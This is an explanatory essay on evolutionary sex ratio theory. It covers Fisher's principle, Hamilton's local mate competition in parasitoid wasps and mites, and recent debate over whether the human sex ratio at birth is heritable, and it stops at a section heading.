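# Sex Ratio Theory and Parent–Offspring Conflict as Tests of Strategic Reasoning about Organisms

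## What does it mean to ask what an organism would choose?

Sex ratio theory in evolutionary biology deals with how many sons and daughters parents produce. The theory of parent–offspring conflict deals with how parents and their young divide food and care, where more for one offspring means less for another. Biologists have applied strategic reasoning to both. They ask what an organism would choose if it aimed to maximise its fitness, which is roughly the number of descendants it can expect to leave, and they treat the answer as a prediction about real organisms. The best-known successes of this method concern sex allocation, the way a parent divides its resources between producing sons and daughters. Seger and Stubblefield, in *Models of sex ratio evolution*, note that people often hail the understanding of sex allocation as a triumph of evolutionary theory.

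Biologists use the same language for things that plainly choose nothing. Wilson gives the example of a cactus in a review of Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). A biologist may say that the cactus has the goal of surviving and that its spines are a strategy against animals that would eat it. The cactus has no psychology, so these words have an extended or metaphorical sense.

A parasitoid wasp is a more useful example because her actions are distinct and a biologist can count their results. Parasitoids are insects whose larvae feed on another insect and kill it. The mother finds a host, such as a fly pupa, and lays a batch of eggs on it. She stores sperm from an earlier mating, and she either fertilises each egg as she lays it or leaves it unfertilised. In wasps, as in ants and bees, fertilised eggs become daughters, with one set of chromosomes from each parent, and unfertilised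 eggs become sons, with a single set from the mother. This system is called haplodiploidy. If a wasp lays twenty eggs and fertilises fifteen, she has five sons, and her sex ratio (the proportion of sons among her offspring) is 0.25.

To ask what a wasp would choose is to ask which inherited tendency would spread. If mothers differ a little in how readily they withhold sperm, and their offspring inherit the difference, the tendency that leaves the most grandchildren becomes more common with each generation. Eventually most wasps behave much as they would if they had worked out the best sex ratio, though nobody supposes that they deliberate. The biologist W. D. Hamilton was careful to include the word "supposedly" when he wrote in 1967 of "an individual supposedly able to choose the sexes of offspring". The predictions can be right or wrong whether or not organisms have goals in any stronger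 sense.

Still, the wasp differs from the cactus in having flexible behaviour. Birch, in another review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, argues that an organism with such flexibility faces something genuinely choice-like, whether or not it is choice in the human sense. A wasp can fertilise one egg and not the next, and she can lay a different mix of sons and daughters on a different host. Biologists call this adjustment of the sex ratio to current circumstances facultative adjustment, and it provides some of the sharpest tests of the theory.

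Gardner (2019) gives a practical reason for asking what an organism would choose, even though the underlying process is a change in gene frequencies. People are good at problems about agents with goals, and logical puzzles that defeat most people become easy when restated in those terms. Gardner expects biologists to notice more patterns and anticipate more effects when they are free to think about organisms in the same way. This is a claim about how biologists think and is not evidence about wasps, but it explains why the fiction might be worth keeping, provided that somebody checks the conclusions drawn from it.

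### The steps of the reasoning

Put loosely, the question has no definite answer. To get a prediction out of it, a biologist has to fill in several things.

1. Name the chooser. Here it is the mother, because she controls fertilisation. Her mate would do better with a larger share of fertilised eggs, since her sons carry none of his genes.
2. List the options. With a fixed number of eggs, the mother can have any sex ratio from 0 to 1, but each extra son costs her a daughter.
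3. Fix the currency in which the options are better or worse. This is fitness, usually counted in grandchildren.
4. Say what the chooser can detect. Some parasitoids can tell whether a host already carries eggs. Hamilton thought it extremely improbable that any could tell how many of those eggs were male.
5. Say what the others are doing, because the value of a son depends on how many other males there are.
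6. Find the choice that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone makes it.

Most of the scientific work and most of the room for error lie in the first five. If what the wasp can detect changes, the predicted sex ratio may change too, even if her body and her host stay the same. A biologist who gets a wrong prediction therefore has several places to look for the mistake. This is useful, but it also makes it tempting to adjust an assumption after seeing the result, which will rescue almost any model.

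The sixth step needs more explanation, because the best choice for one individual can stop being the best once others copy it. Suppose that in a large population, where any male may mate with any female, parents invest slightly too little in sons. A mother could then do best by producing only sons, since males are scarce and each can expect more than his share of matings. But if every mother did this, the next generation would have no females, and a mother who produced daughters would do far better.

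The biologist is looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy, the name John Maynard Smith and George Price gave in 1973 to a strategy that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone follows it. Hamilton, who had earlier used the word "unbeatable", warned against calling such a strategy optimal without qualification, because it need not be the best reply to any strategy other than itself. It also need not be good for the population or the species. Each mother could be following a stable strategy even though all of them would have more grandchildren under some other arrangement, because no individual has reason to keep to that arrangement.

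An evolutionarily stable state is a weaker notion because it is a stable mix in the population as a whole and does not fix what each individual does. In a large population with random mating, for example, a ratio of half sons and half daughters can be stable whether every mother produces equal numbers of sons and daughters or half the mothers produce only sons and the other half only daughters.

Biologists can also do the whole calculation without imagining an organism that chooses. Seger and Stubblefield distinguish two kinds of sex ratio model. The older and more intuitive kind expresses strategic reasoning mathematically. It asks how common a parent's genes will be in later generations if the parent has a given mix of sons and daughters. The other kind follows particular gene variants that cause different sex ratios and works out whether a new variant can spread. It is less intuitive,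 but it guards against a mistake that is easy to make with the first kind. A variant that makes mothers produce more sons will tend to accumulate in males, where it has no effect if mothers alone control the sex ratio. Seger and Stubblefield say that it is not obvious in advance whether this changes the outcome, and that biologists have to build the explicit genetic model to find out.

### Fitness and relatedness

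Fitness here means an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations. To compare sex ratios, we have to count grandchildren as well as offspring. A mother who lays twenty eggs has twenty offspring whatever their sex, and her choice of sex ratio makes a difference only when those offspring breed.

"Expected" ordinarily means an average over luck, but that average can be a poor guide to what selection favours. Birch gives an example that he credits to the economist Arthur Robson. Organisms of one type have either 1 or 9 offspring, with equal probability, and organisms of a second type have either 1 or 8. An individual trying to have as many offspring as possible should prefer to be the first type. But suppose that good and bad years affect all organisms of the first type together, while each organism of the second type has its own luck. The second type then multiplies by about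 4.5 in every generation. The first multiplies by 9 in a good year and by 1 in a bad one, which comes to a factor of 3 per generation over the long run. Selection therefore favours the second type, even though a sensible individual would choose to be the first. The standard sex ratio models avoid this problem by assuming that no luck is shared by a whole type, which could be false of a particular species.

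The other basic quantity is relatedness, the probability, above the population average, that two individuals share a gene by descent, meaning that both inherited copies of the same gene from a recent ancestor. Relatedness is measured against the average because members of a species have most of their genes in common anyway, and selection acts on the differences.

In animals with two sets of chromosomes in both sexes, such as birds and mammals, a parent passes half of its genes to each offspring, so parent and offspring have a relatedness of 1/2. Full siblings also have a relatedness of 1/2. A gene in one sibling has a 1/2 chance of having come from the mother, and if it did, there is a 1/2 chance that she passed the same copy to the other sibling, which gives 1/4. The same calculation for the father adds another 1/4. Half siblings with the same mother and unrelated fathers share genes only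 through her, so their relatedness is 1/4. These values assume that the parents are unrelated to each other.

Haplodiploidy changes how closely siblings are related. A father wasp has a single set of chromosomes and gives all of it to every daughter, so full sisters all share the paternal half of their genes and have a relatedness of 3/4. A sister's relatedness to her brother is only 1/4, because he has no genes from her father.

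These fractions matter most when two parties have a stake in the same outcome. A mother bird is related by 1/2 to each of her chicks, while each chick is related by 1 to itself and by 1/2 to a full sibling. Strategic reasoning can therefore give different answers about how to divide a meal, depending on whether the mother or a chick is choosing. In such cases the first step, naming the chooser, means determining who actually has control.

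### What counts as a successful prediction

Most traits are poor tests of this kind of reasoning. A biologist can suggest that a cactus's spines protect it, but to predict their length she would need to know how much of the plant's resources they take to grow, how much each extra millimetre deters grazing animals, and how both affect the plant's number of descendants.

Sex ratios are easier on every count. A biologist can measure them by counting sons and daughters. Their link to fitness is direct, because the trait is the mix of offspring through which the parent passes on its genes. The theory also often predicts a specific ratio before anyone has measured it. Seger and Stubblefield attribute the success of sex ratio models to three features: simple mathematical expressions can represent the relevant biology, biologists can measure the relevant factors in nature, where they vary within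 and between species, and the differences in fitness are often large.

In the standard model, the stable share of reproductive effort put into sons is 50 per cent. If a population puts in 49 per cent, a mother who produces only sons has a fitness 2 per cent above the average. At 45 per cent, her advantage is 11 per cent. Selection that strong can change a trait substantially in a modest number of generations. Close to the stable point, the advantage shrinks towards nothing, so the model predicts the population's average much more firmly than any one mother's behaviour.

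According to Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, biologists who reason this way look for stable traits and assume that selection will overcome any genetic or developmental obstacle to a trait that matters enough. They regard sex ratios as so clearly tied to evolutionary success that it is reasonable to expect a stable outcome. The assumption is a fair starting point, but a test of the theory has to allow that it may be wrong.

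Claims that a prediction "worked" can mean very different things. The least demanding test is whether the trait changes in the predicted direction. Theory predicts that a wasp sharing a host with another mother should produce a larger proportion of sons than a lone mother, because a lone mother's sons mostly compete with one another for mates. If the proportion rises when a second mother is present, the result is consistent with the theory, but also with any rival theory that predicts a rise. A harder test is whether the average matches the predicted value. If the model predicts a proportion of 0.25 for two mothers on a host, an average of 0.35 fails this test, even though it is higher than the lone mother's figure, as predicted.

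The hardest test is to predict the sex ratio each individual produces. An average of 0.25 could come from wasps that all produce close to a quarter sons, or from a population in which half the mothers produce 10 per cent sons and the other half 40. Each mother makes the predicted choice only in the first population. Seger and Stubblefield claim only that real organisms often adjust their sex ratios in ways that are "at least qualitatively" like the predictions, which is the least demanding kind of success. The individual test is fair only where the theory specifies an individual's behaviour. If the theory predicts only a stable mix in the population, wide variation in sex ratio between broods is no evidence against it.

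Biologists often count the adults that emerge from a host, but the theory concerns the eggs that the mother laid. The two counts can differ because in some parasitoids male larvae survive crowding better than female larvae do. If two mothers lay on one host, the share of sons among the emerging adults may rise even though neither mother has changed the sex ratio of her eggs. The rise would seem to confirm a prediction about the mothers' choices, but it would have happened because more of their daughters died.

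## Why do most species produce about as many sons as daughters?

In most species with separate sexes, about half the young are male. Yet a herd of cattle grows faster with few males than with many, because one bull can mate with many cows. If selection favoured whatever made populations grow, we would expect males to be scarce in almost every species.

The usual explanation comes from the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, in one dense passage of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Charles Darwin had given a similar argument in the first edition of *The Descent of Man* in 1871 but removed it from the second, the edition Fisher owned. Carl Düsing, at the University of Jena, had published a mathematical version in 1883 and 1884. Fisher's reasoning is close to Düsing's, but he added the idea that selection equalises parental investment in the two sexes, which need not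 mean equal numbers. Most biologists call this explanation Fisher's principle, but Orzack and Hardy (2021), in *Does the lack of heritability of human sex ratios require a rethink*, prefer "Düsing-Fisher principle".

### Fisher's argument

Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have exactly as many offspring as the females. If there are fewer males than females, the average male has more offspring than the average female.

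If 40 males and 60 females mate at random and produce 240 young, the average male has 6 offspring and the average female has 4. Suppose each of their mothers had ten offspring. A mother whose brood matched the population, with four sons and six daughters, would have 48 grandchildren, 24 through her sons and 24 through her daughters. A mother of ten sons would have 60, or 25 per cent more, and a mother of ten daughters would have 40.

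If offspring inherit the tendency to produce sons, that tendency spreads and males become more common, which reduces the advantage of producing them. Once there are 50 males and 50 females, the same 240 young average 4.8 per male and 4.8 per female, so a mother of ten has 48 grandchildren on average, whatever her mix of sons and daughters. The same reasoning applies in reverse if females are the scarcer sex.

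A short formula covers all these cases. If a fraction S of the breeding population is male and a mother's own sex ratio is s, her fitness relative to the average is

W = ½ [ s/S + (1 − s)/(1 − S) ].

When s = 1 and S = 0.4, W is 1.25. When S = ½, s drops out and W is 1 for every mother. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the value of a trait depends on how common it already is.

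### Why expenditure matters more than numbers

In the calculation, a son and a daughter took the same resources to raise. If a son instead took twice as much, a mother could raise either twelve daughters or six sons. In a population with equal numbers of males and females, each son would bring her as many grandchildren as each daughter, so she would have more grandchildren by raising daughters. Daughters would become more common until there were two females for every male. The average male would then have twice as many offspring as the average female, and six sons would give a mother as many grandchildren as twelve daughters. The stable outcome is one son to two daughters, with half of all parental resources going to each sex.

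This holds even if a few males do nearly all the mating. Suppose 50 males and 50 females produce 200 young, but five of the males father all of them. Those five have 40 offspring each and the other 45 have none, but males still average four, as females do. A mother of ten sons can expect one of them to succeed, which gives her 40 grandchildren, the same number a mother of ten daughters can expect. The mother of sons faces more variation around that number, but because each son succeeds or fails independently, the average is the right guide to what selection favours.

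Deaths affect the sex ratio that parents should produce only if they happen during parental care. If half of all males die after leaving their parents and before breeding, the survivors have twice as many matings each. A son's prospects at independence are therefore unchanged, and parents should still put equal total effort into each sex. This holds only if the death rate is unrelated to the genes that influence the sex ratio. When a son dies during parental care, his parents save the rest of the effort they would have put into him. Suppose that raising a child to independence takes 10 units of effort, that a child who dies early takes 2, and that 20 per cent of boys and 10 per cent of girls die early. The average boy then takes 8.4 units and the average girl 9.2. Total effort is equal when 52.3 per cent of births are male, although by the end of care boys make up only 49.3 per cent of the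 surviving children.

Fisher explained the slight excess of boys among human births by their greater likelihood of dying young. This explanation is reasonable but hard to test. As Orzack and Hardy point out, nobody knows at what age human parental investment ends, so it is unclear at what age to compare the observed ratio with the predicted one. *Balancing the Last Birth* (2025) also derives a male excess from child mortality, but with a different model. In this model, the ratio among all births can stay biased while the ratio among last-born children settles at one to one. The model measures fitness by the offspring of successful mating pairs, not by descendants in the whole population, so its argument differs from Fisher's and does not support it.

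### Experiments that started from a biased population

A more direct test is to start with a population that has too many of one sex and see whether later generations move towards equality. This requires a species in which parents differ genetically in the sex ratio they produce, since otherwise selection cannot change the ratio.

The Atlantic silverside, a small fish of the North American coast, meets the requirement because its sex depends partly on the temperature at which the larva develops, and individuals differ genetically in how they respond. In *Evolution of a balanced sex ratio by frequency-dependent selection in a fish* (1990), Conover and Van Voorhees kept five populations at constant temperatures for five to six years, or roughly as many generations, since silversides normally live for about a year. The artificial temperatures at first produced a large excess of one sex, but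 the minority sex increased over the following generations until the ratio was balanced.

In 1994, Basolo ran an experiment on platyfish, which have three kinds of sex chromosome, W, X and Y. XX, WX and WY fish are female, and XY and YY fish are male. Many crosses give equal numbers of sons and daughters, but an XX female mated to a YY male has only sons, while a WX female mated to an XY male has three daughters for every son. A population's sex ratio therefore depends on which chromosomes are common, and it can evolve as their frequencies change. Orzack and Hardy cite the silverside and platyfish experiments as confirmation that frequency-dependent selection can bring a population to the equilibrium.

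The sex ratio changed more slowly in the fruit fly *Drosophila mediopunctata*. In some males of this species, far more than half of the successful sperm carry the X chromosome, so these males father mostly daughters. Carvalho, Sampaio and colleagues (1998), in *An experimental demonstration of Fisher's principle*, used this trait to create populations with too many females. They described their experiment as the first to satisfy all of Fisher's assumptions. The proportion of males rose from 16 per cent to 32 per cent in 49 generations, as gene variants that favoured sons accumulated on chromosomes other than X and Y. They estimated that the flies would need 330 generations, or 29 years, to reach 49 per cent.

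That is very slow for selection of this strength. When only 16 per cent of the population is male, the formula above gives a parent who has only sons about three times the average number of grandchildren. But the population had no such parents, only variants that altered the ratio by smaller amounts, and their advantage shrank as the population approached equality. The experiment supports Fisher on the direction of change, but a wild population could remain well away from the equilibrium for a long time, so finding one there would not show that the theory had failed.

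### Do X and Y chromosomes explain equality without selection?

Song and Zhang (2024) observe in *In search of the genetic variants of human sex ratio at birth* that most species in which researchers have seen Fisher's principle operating do not determine sex with a simple pair of chromosomes. They call the evidence scarce for species that do, such as mammals and birds.

There is also a simpler explanation for the roughly equal sex ratio in these species. A man has one X and one Y chromosome. When his body makes sperm, the two separate, and each sperm receives one or the other. An egg always carries an X, so the sperm determines the child's sex. If equal numbers of sperm carry each chromosome and both kinds are equally good at fertilising eggs, boys and girls will be about equally common even if selection has never acted on the sex ratio. This explanation and Fisher's both predict rough equality,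 so we can't decide between them by observing it.

Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by looking for inherited differences in the tendency to produce sons, which selection could act on. If a man's tendency to have sons is partly genetic, his brothers and sisters should share some of it, and their children should resemble his in sex more often than chance would predict. Zietsch and colleagues (2020) found no such resemblance in about 14 million pairs of cousins, drawn from Swedish population records covering 4.7 million births. Their estimate of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, was 0.0006, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.0008 to 0.002. They concluded that Fisher's principle was untenable for humans and that fair segregation, together with a difference between the sexes in deaths before birth, accounts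 for the human ratio.

Orzack and Hardy accept the Swedish study's finding but not its conclusion. A trait can pass from parent to child without being heritable in the statistical sense, because heritability requires genetic differences within the population. In a population with equal numbers of sons and daughters, heritability is zero if every couple has genes for an even mix, and highest if half the couples have genes for sons only and half for daughters only. Reaching the equilibrium can also erase the evidence of how a population got there. The selection may have happened long before humans evolved, perhaps in the first mammals or primates, and many other primates have birth ratios similar to ours. Lehtonen (2021) also published a comment on the Swedish study.

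Zietsch and colleagues replied with simulations in which Fisher's principle did not eliminate existing heritability. Their reply is partly persuasive, because when the sexes are equally common, parents do equally well with any mix of sons and daughters. Selection therefore does little to eliminate variants that alter the mix, and mutation should keep supplying new ones. Nearly every other measured human trait is heritable to some degree, so anyone who thinks selection still maintains the human sex ratio has to explain why the tendency to have sons or daughters appears not to be heritable.

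### Could the inherited differences be there but hidden?

Song and Zhang's explanation is that a couple's children are a very poor measure of the couple's tendency to have sons. For a parent with one child, the error in estimating the tendency is as large as the tendency itself, and with three children it is still 58 per cent. To show how this affects heritability, they took the heights of participants in the UK Biobank, a large British genetic database, and rescaled them into imaginary tendencies to have sons, with an average of 0.5 and a heritability of 0.43. They then drew the sexes of the children at random according to each tendency. The heritability of the outcome fell to about 0.0007, so a strongly inherited tendency could in principle appear not to be inherited at all.

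Song and Zhang also searched for genes that affect the sex ratio of offspring. The database does not record the sexes of participants' children, so they used participants' 873,715 brothers and sisters as the offspring of the participants' parents. One rare variant, with a frequency of 0.25 per cent, narrowly passed the statistical threshold. People with one copy had 1,517 brothers and 1,700 sisters, which is 47 per cent male, against 52 per cent for everyone else. But neighbouring variants, which people usually inherit together with it, showed no association. Song and Zhang say the result could be spurious, and their estimate of heritability was indistinguishable from zero.

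The newest reply is *No Evidence of Genetic Basis to Variation in Human Offspring Sex Ratio*, by Harper, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2026), who include Zietsch. They found a serious error in the claim that the Swedish study was too weak to detect anything. Song and Zhang had calculated that it had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting a variant that about one person in five carries and that shifts the chance of a son by ten percentage points. They had used a threshold meant for searches through millions of variants. With the right threshold, the chance is 90 per cent. The result of the height simulation also depended on how widely the imaginary tendencies were spread, and people differ unusually little in height relative to the average. With the original spread, the chance of detecting the tendencies in the Swedish data was only 13 per cent at a heritability of 40 per cent, and 56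 per cent even if the tendency was wholly genetic. When Harper and colleagues doubled the spread, the tendencies would nearly always have been detected at a heritability of 40 per cent or more.

So a hidden tendency is still possible, but it has to be small or vary little between people. Song and Zhang also simulated 800,000 years of human evolution in which the best sex ratio shifted from 50 to 52.4 per cent male. Harper and colleagues re-examined the 40 combinations of mutation rate and mutation size in these simulations and found that only three moved the population more than halfway to the new ratio and left heritability low enough to match the data. They conclude that Fisher's principle is not a valid explanation of the human ratio. This is a good argument against recent selection for a slight excess of boys, but a much weaker one against Orzack and Hardy's suggestion that selection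 acted on an ancestor and left a mechanism that now varies very little.

### Do some families run to boys or girls?

A 2025 study of American nurses seemed to reopen the question. Wang and colleagues examined more than 146,000 pregnancies among 58,000 women and found more families with children all of one sex than chance would predict. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Biological sex at birth isn’t random, study finds* quotes the senior researcher, Jorge Chavarro, as telling parents of two or three girls that their next child is more likely than not to be another girl.

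Lok and Schnitzer (2025), in *Sex at birth could well be a biological coin toss*, traced the pattern to parents' decisions about when to stop having children. Among the nurses' families with two children, 42.6 per cent had a third if the first two were of the same sex, and 35.4 per cent did if they had one of each. In a group of 1,000 two-child families, half of them with matching children, about 213 of the matching families and 177 of the mixed ones would have a third child. Matching families would then make up 55 per cent of the larger families, even though chance alone determined each child's sex.

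Lok and Schnitzer allowed for these decisions and calculated that the first three children should all be the same sex in 27.43 per cent of families with at least three. The observed figure was 27.51 per cent, while a calculation that ignored parents' choices gave 25.08. Wang and colleagues had tried to correct for those choices by leaving out each family's last child, but this increases the distortion because it gives more weight to the children whose sexes influenced the decision. A better check is to look only at the sex of the next child. After two or more boys and no girls, the next child was a boy 51.5 per cent of the time, against 51.6 per cent expected. The nurses' data therefore give no reason to think that couples differ in their tendency to have sons.

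### Why is the segregation fair?

Even if chance decides the sex of each human child at nearly even odds, we can still ask what keeps the odds even. Suppose a mutant Y chromosome ensured that only sperm carrying it fertilized eggs. A man with this chromosome would have only sons, all of them carriers, and the mutation would spread even as females became scarce. If one male in a thousand carried it at first and each female had two offspring, the expected number of females would fall below one by the fifteenth generation. But a gene on another chromosome that disabled the mutant Y would also spread, because its carriers would have daughters when daughters were scarce. This is Fisher's argument again, and something very like it happened in fruit flies, whose X and Y chromosomes are not always passed on equally.

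Some men may carry a Y chromosome that gets into more than half of their successful sperm. Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*, searched the family records of 76,445 people in Utah and found a male line in which 33 fathers over seven generations had 60 sons and 29 daughters. Such a chromosome would produce this pattern, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Chance alone would produce a ratio this skewed in about one in a thousand families of this size, and they searched many lines. Corrected for the number of lines, the probability is 0.025, but the correction covers only lines with more than 75 recorded children, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Nobody has yet examined sperm from the family.

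Fair segregation can therefore be the mechanism that produces the equal ratio, while selection is part of the reason the mechanism persists. Orzack and Hardy add that selection may have favoured fair segregation for reasons unrelated to the sex ratio, and they consider it unresolved whether and when Fisher's principle shaped the human ratio. That seems right, and it means that looking for equal sex ratios in mammals is a poor way to test strategic reasoning. A wasp that controls fertilisation is not constrained by fair segregation, and when her sons will compete with one another for mates, the same reasoning predicts that she should produce far fewer of them.

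## Why should a mother have fewer sons when brothers compete for mates?

In many small insects, males compete for mates only locally, often with their brothers, whereas Fisher's argument assumes that they compete with males from the whole population. Suppose a parasitoid wasp lays twenty eggs on a fly pupa that no other wasp finds, and her offspring mate with one another before the daughters leave to find new hosts. Her sons can mate only with her daughters. If one son can mate with all of them, a second son adds no grandchildren, whereas a daughter in his place would have added some.

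Local mate competition occurs when related males, usually brothers, compete for mates within one patch. Hamilton worked out its consequences in 1967 with a simple model. Each patch, such as a fly pupa or a fig, receives n foundresses, the mothers that lay eggs there. Each foundress lays the same number of eggs, and the offspring mate at random within the patch. The sons die there, while the mated daughters from all patches disperse, mix and settle at random in new patches.

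### The stable sex ratio

A mother's genes leave the patch in two ways, in her daughters and in the sperm that her sons have given to females. When both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, a daughter and a mating by a son are worth the same, because each gives the mother one child's share in a future brood. Let s be one mother's proportion of sons and r the proportion that the other n − 1 mothers have. Her fitness per egg is then

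W = (1 − s) + [s / (s + (n − 1)r)] × [(1 − s) + (n − 1)(1 − r)].

The first term is the number of her daughters. The fraction is her sons' share of the males in the patch, and the last bracket is the number of females they can mate with.

Now let every mother have the same ratio r, and let one of them replace a daughter with a son. This has three effects.

- She loses a daughter, which costs her 1.
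- The new son can expect (1 − r)/r matings, the number of females per male in the patch. But one in n of those matings would have gone to his brothers anyway, so her sons' total rises by only (n − 1)/n of that number.
- The missing daughter would have been a mate for somebody, and the mother's own sons would have had a 1/n chance of being the one. This costs her another 1/n.

At the stable ratio the gain equals the two losses:

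(n − 1)(1 − r)/(nr) = 1 + 1/n, which gives r = (n − 1)/2n.

With two foundresses, a quarter of each one's offspring should be sons. The proportion should be a third with three foundresses and 45 per cent with ten, and it approaches Fisher's half as their number grows.

An example with two mothers who lay twelve eggs each in the same patch shows why a ratio of one-quarter sons is stable. Each mother's score is her number of daughters plus the number of matings her sons get. If both have six sons and six daughters, each scores 12, or 1.00 per egg. If one has three sons and nine daughters instead, the patch contains nine males and fifteen females. Her sons get a third of the matings, which is five, so she scores 14, or 1.17 per egg. If both mothers have three sons, each scores 18, or 1.50 per egg. A mother who then switches to six sons has six daughters and ten matings, so her score drops to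 16, or 1.33 per egg. Whatever proportion of sons, r, the other mother has, a mother's best proportion is √r − r, which is never above 1/4.

The mother who switched to six sons scores 16, while her neighbour, who kept to three, now scores only 14. She does better than her neighbour but still loses overall, because her descendants also compete with those from other patches, where both mothers had three sons and scored 18 each.

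Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, consider a population where half of every mother's offspring are sons. A mother who has slightly fewer sons does better than the population average, but her neighbours do better still, because her extra daughters are mates for their sons. Taylor and Bulmer call this a type of local altruism. It pays only if there are other patches to outcompete. With a single patch, the stable proportion of sons is a half, however few mothers there are. With two patches of two mothers each it is a third, with ten such patches it is 0.26, and with very many it is Hamilton's quarter. The bias also shrinks if some of the young mate elsewhere. If half of them mate at random across a large population, three eighths of the offspring of two mothers sharing a patch should be sons.

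For a lone foundress, the formula gives zero sons. With no sons, all her daughters would go unmated, so zero has to mean the fewest sons that can mate with all of them. In a brood of twenty, that might be one son, or two if there is a real risk that one dies young.

### Two causes of the bias

Duncan, Marinosci and colleagues (2023), in *Transgenerational cues about local mate competition affect offspring sex ratios*, give two reasons for having fewer sons. Each son competes with fewer brothers, and he has more potential mates because the mother has replaced some of his brothers with sisters. The calculation above includes both effects, since competition between brothers reduces what an extra son gains, and he takes the place of a sister who could have been a mate. With only the first effect, the stable ratio would be (n − 1)/(2n − 1), or a third for two mothers. The second effect lowers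 it to a quarter.

The bias reverses in some primates, where sons leave home while daughters stay and compete for limited food, which favors mothers who have more sons. Frank (1986), in *Hierarchical Selection Theory and Sex Ratios*, gives the stable proportion of sons in a model of this kind as n/(2n − 1), where n is the number of mothers. For two mothers, that is two thirds. The bias is weaker than under local mate competition because extra sons don't increase the food available to their sisters, whereas extra daughters increase the number of mates available to their brothers.

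### The correction for wasps

Hamilton also simulated the case of two foundresses, using haplodiploid inheritance because most of the animals that interested him had it. The unbeatable ratio fell between 0.205 and 0.215 rather than at 0.25, and he could not explain why. Taylor and Bulmer solved the puzzle by following a gene variant through every kind of mated pair, which gave an exact ratio of 3/14, or about 0.214.

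The difference comes from inbreeding. If mating takes place within patches that n mothers founded, 1/n of matings are between brother and sister, so a mother's mate often carries some of the same genes as she does. Only her daughters receive his genes, so inbreeding makes her more closely related to them and leaves her relatedness to her sons unchanged. The corrected formula is

r = (n − 1)/2n × (1 + F)/(1 + 2F).

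F is the inbreeding coefficient, the probability, above the population average, that a mother's two copies of a gene are identical by descent. Under the model's assumptions, it settles at 1/(4n − 3) for n foundresses, which is 0.2 for two. By Frank's formulas, the mother is then related by 1/2 to a son and by 2/3 to a daughter. The correction factor is 1.2/1.4, or 6/7, which lowers the predicted proportion of sons from 1/4 to 3/14. With ten foundresses, the correction lowers it only from 0.45 to 0.44.

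The sex ratio depends on how much siblings compete with one another for a share of the next generation. Inbreeding often accompanies this competition, but Taylor and Bulmer argue that it does not cause the whole bias. In their model with two sets of chromosomes in both sexes, a small population confined to one patch becomes completely inbred, yet its stable sex ratio is still a half.

If mothers can recognise relatives, then by the same reasoning a female who has mated with her brother should have fewer sons than one who has mated with a stranger. Duncan and colleagues tested this in the two-spotted spider mite, a haplodiploid crop pest, using 28 pairs of siblings and 24 unrelated pairs. They found no difference, and they say that nobody has found one in any other species. The mites can recognise kin, so an inability to do so is not an obvious explanation. Males may influence the sex ratio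 in their own interest, and mothers may do better to ignore any cue a mate provides. The result is evidence against individual adjustment, but much weaker evidence against the correction itself, which depends on the average level of inbreeding and does not require a mother to know anything about her mate.

### Who is choosing?

So far the mother has controlled the sex ratio, but the stable ratio changes a great deal if something else does. A gene on the Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so daughters help transmit it only as mates for the sons. The first of the three effects listed earlier, the loss of a daughter, therefore drops out. The balance is then (n − 1)(1 − r)/(nr) = 1/n, and the stable ratio is (n − 1)/n, twice what it is for the mother. In a large population with random mating it reaches 1, as with the runaway Y chromosome in the previous section. By contrast, selection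 on elements that pass only through mothers favours no more sons than are needed to mate with the daughters.

A haplodiploid father has a genetic interest in his mate's sons only because she is sometimes his sister, and her sons then carry some of the same genes as he does. Hamilton's simulations put the father's best sex ratio at about 0.07 for two foundresses, but he did not know whether it would be higher or lower for three. It is lower, according to Taylor and Bulmer's formula for n foundresses, (n − 1)/(n(4n − 1)).

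| Foundresses | Mother, both sexes with two sets of chromosomes | Mother, haplodiploid | Father, haplodiploid | Gene on the Y chromosome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

If a biologist misidentifies which parent controls the sex ratio, the model's prediction for two foundresses will be off by a factor of three, even if everything else in the model is correct.

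### Hamilton's table of insects and mites

Hamilton supported the theory with a table of 26 species or genera, from 16 families of wasps, beetles, thrips and mites, in which brothers usually mate with sisters. Males are scarce in nearly all of them. They make up about 2 per cent of a typical batch in the wasp *Melittobia acasta* and less than 5 per cent in the mite *Pyemotes ventricosus*. In another mite, *Acarophenax tribolii*, about 7 per cent are male, and they usually mate and die before they are born.

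Species with a shortage of males also share other features. Siblings develop together in groups, usually with at least one male in each. The males emerge first, can mate many times, and are often wingless or unwilling to leave. Females mate immediately and store enough sperm for all their eggs. In all these species, males probably develop from unfertilised eggs.

The theory does not fit the data perfectly. Among 108 broods of the wasp *Cephalonomia quadridentata* from mothers known to have mated, 59 had exactly one male among the females, but 30 had no males and 9 had no females. An all-female brood is less damaging than it might seem, because an unmated female of this species can lay unfertilised eggs, mate with one of the resulting sons and then produce daughters.

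A more serious weakness of the table as a test is that Hamilton compiled it from species that combine sibling mating with a shortage of males, so it doesn't show how often either occurs without the other. His comparison of bark beetles is better evidence, because it includes species in which the theory predicts no bias. In *Poecilips gedeanus*, which has the habits of the species in the table, only 21 of 196 beetles were male. In *Carposinus perakensis*, where the male probably mates with the female in her new gallery after they have left home, 26 of 58 were male. In a third group, several females join one male at a new host, yet the sexes are about equally common at birth, so a male's ability to mate with many females doesn't explain why males are scarce in other species. *Dendroctonus monticolae* was harder to explain, because about a third of the beetles were male although fewer than 1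 per cent of females had mated before dispersing. Hamilton could only suggest that the sample might not be typical.

### Imposing mate competition on spider mites

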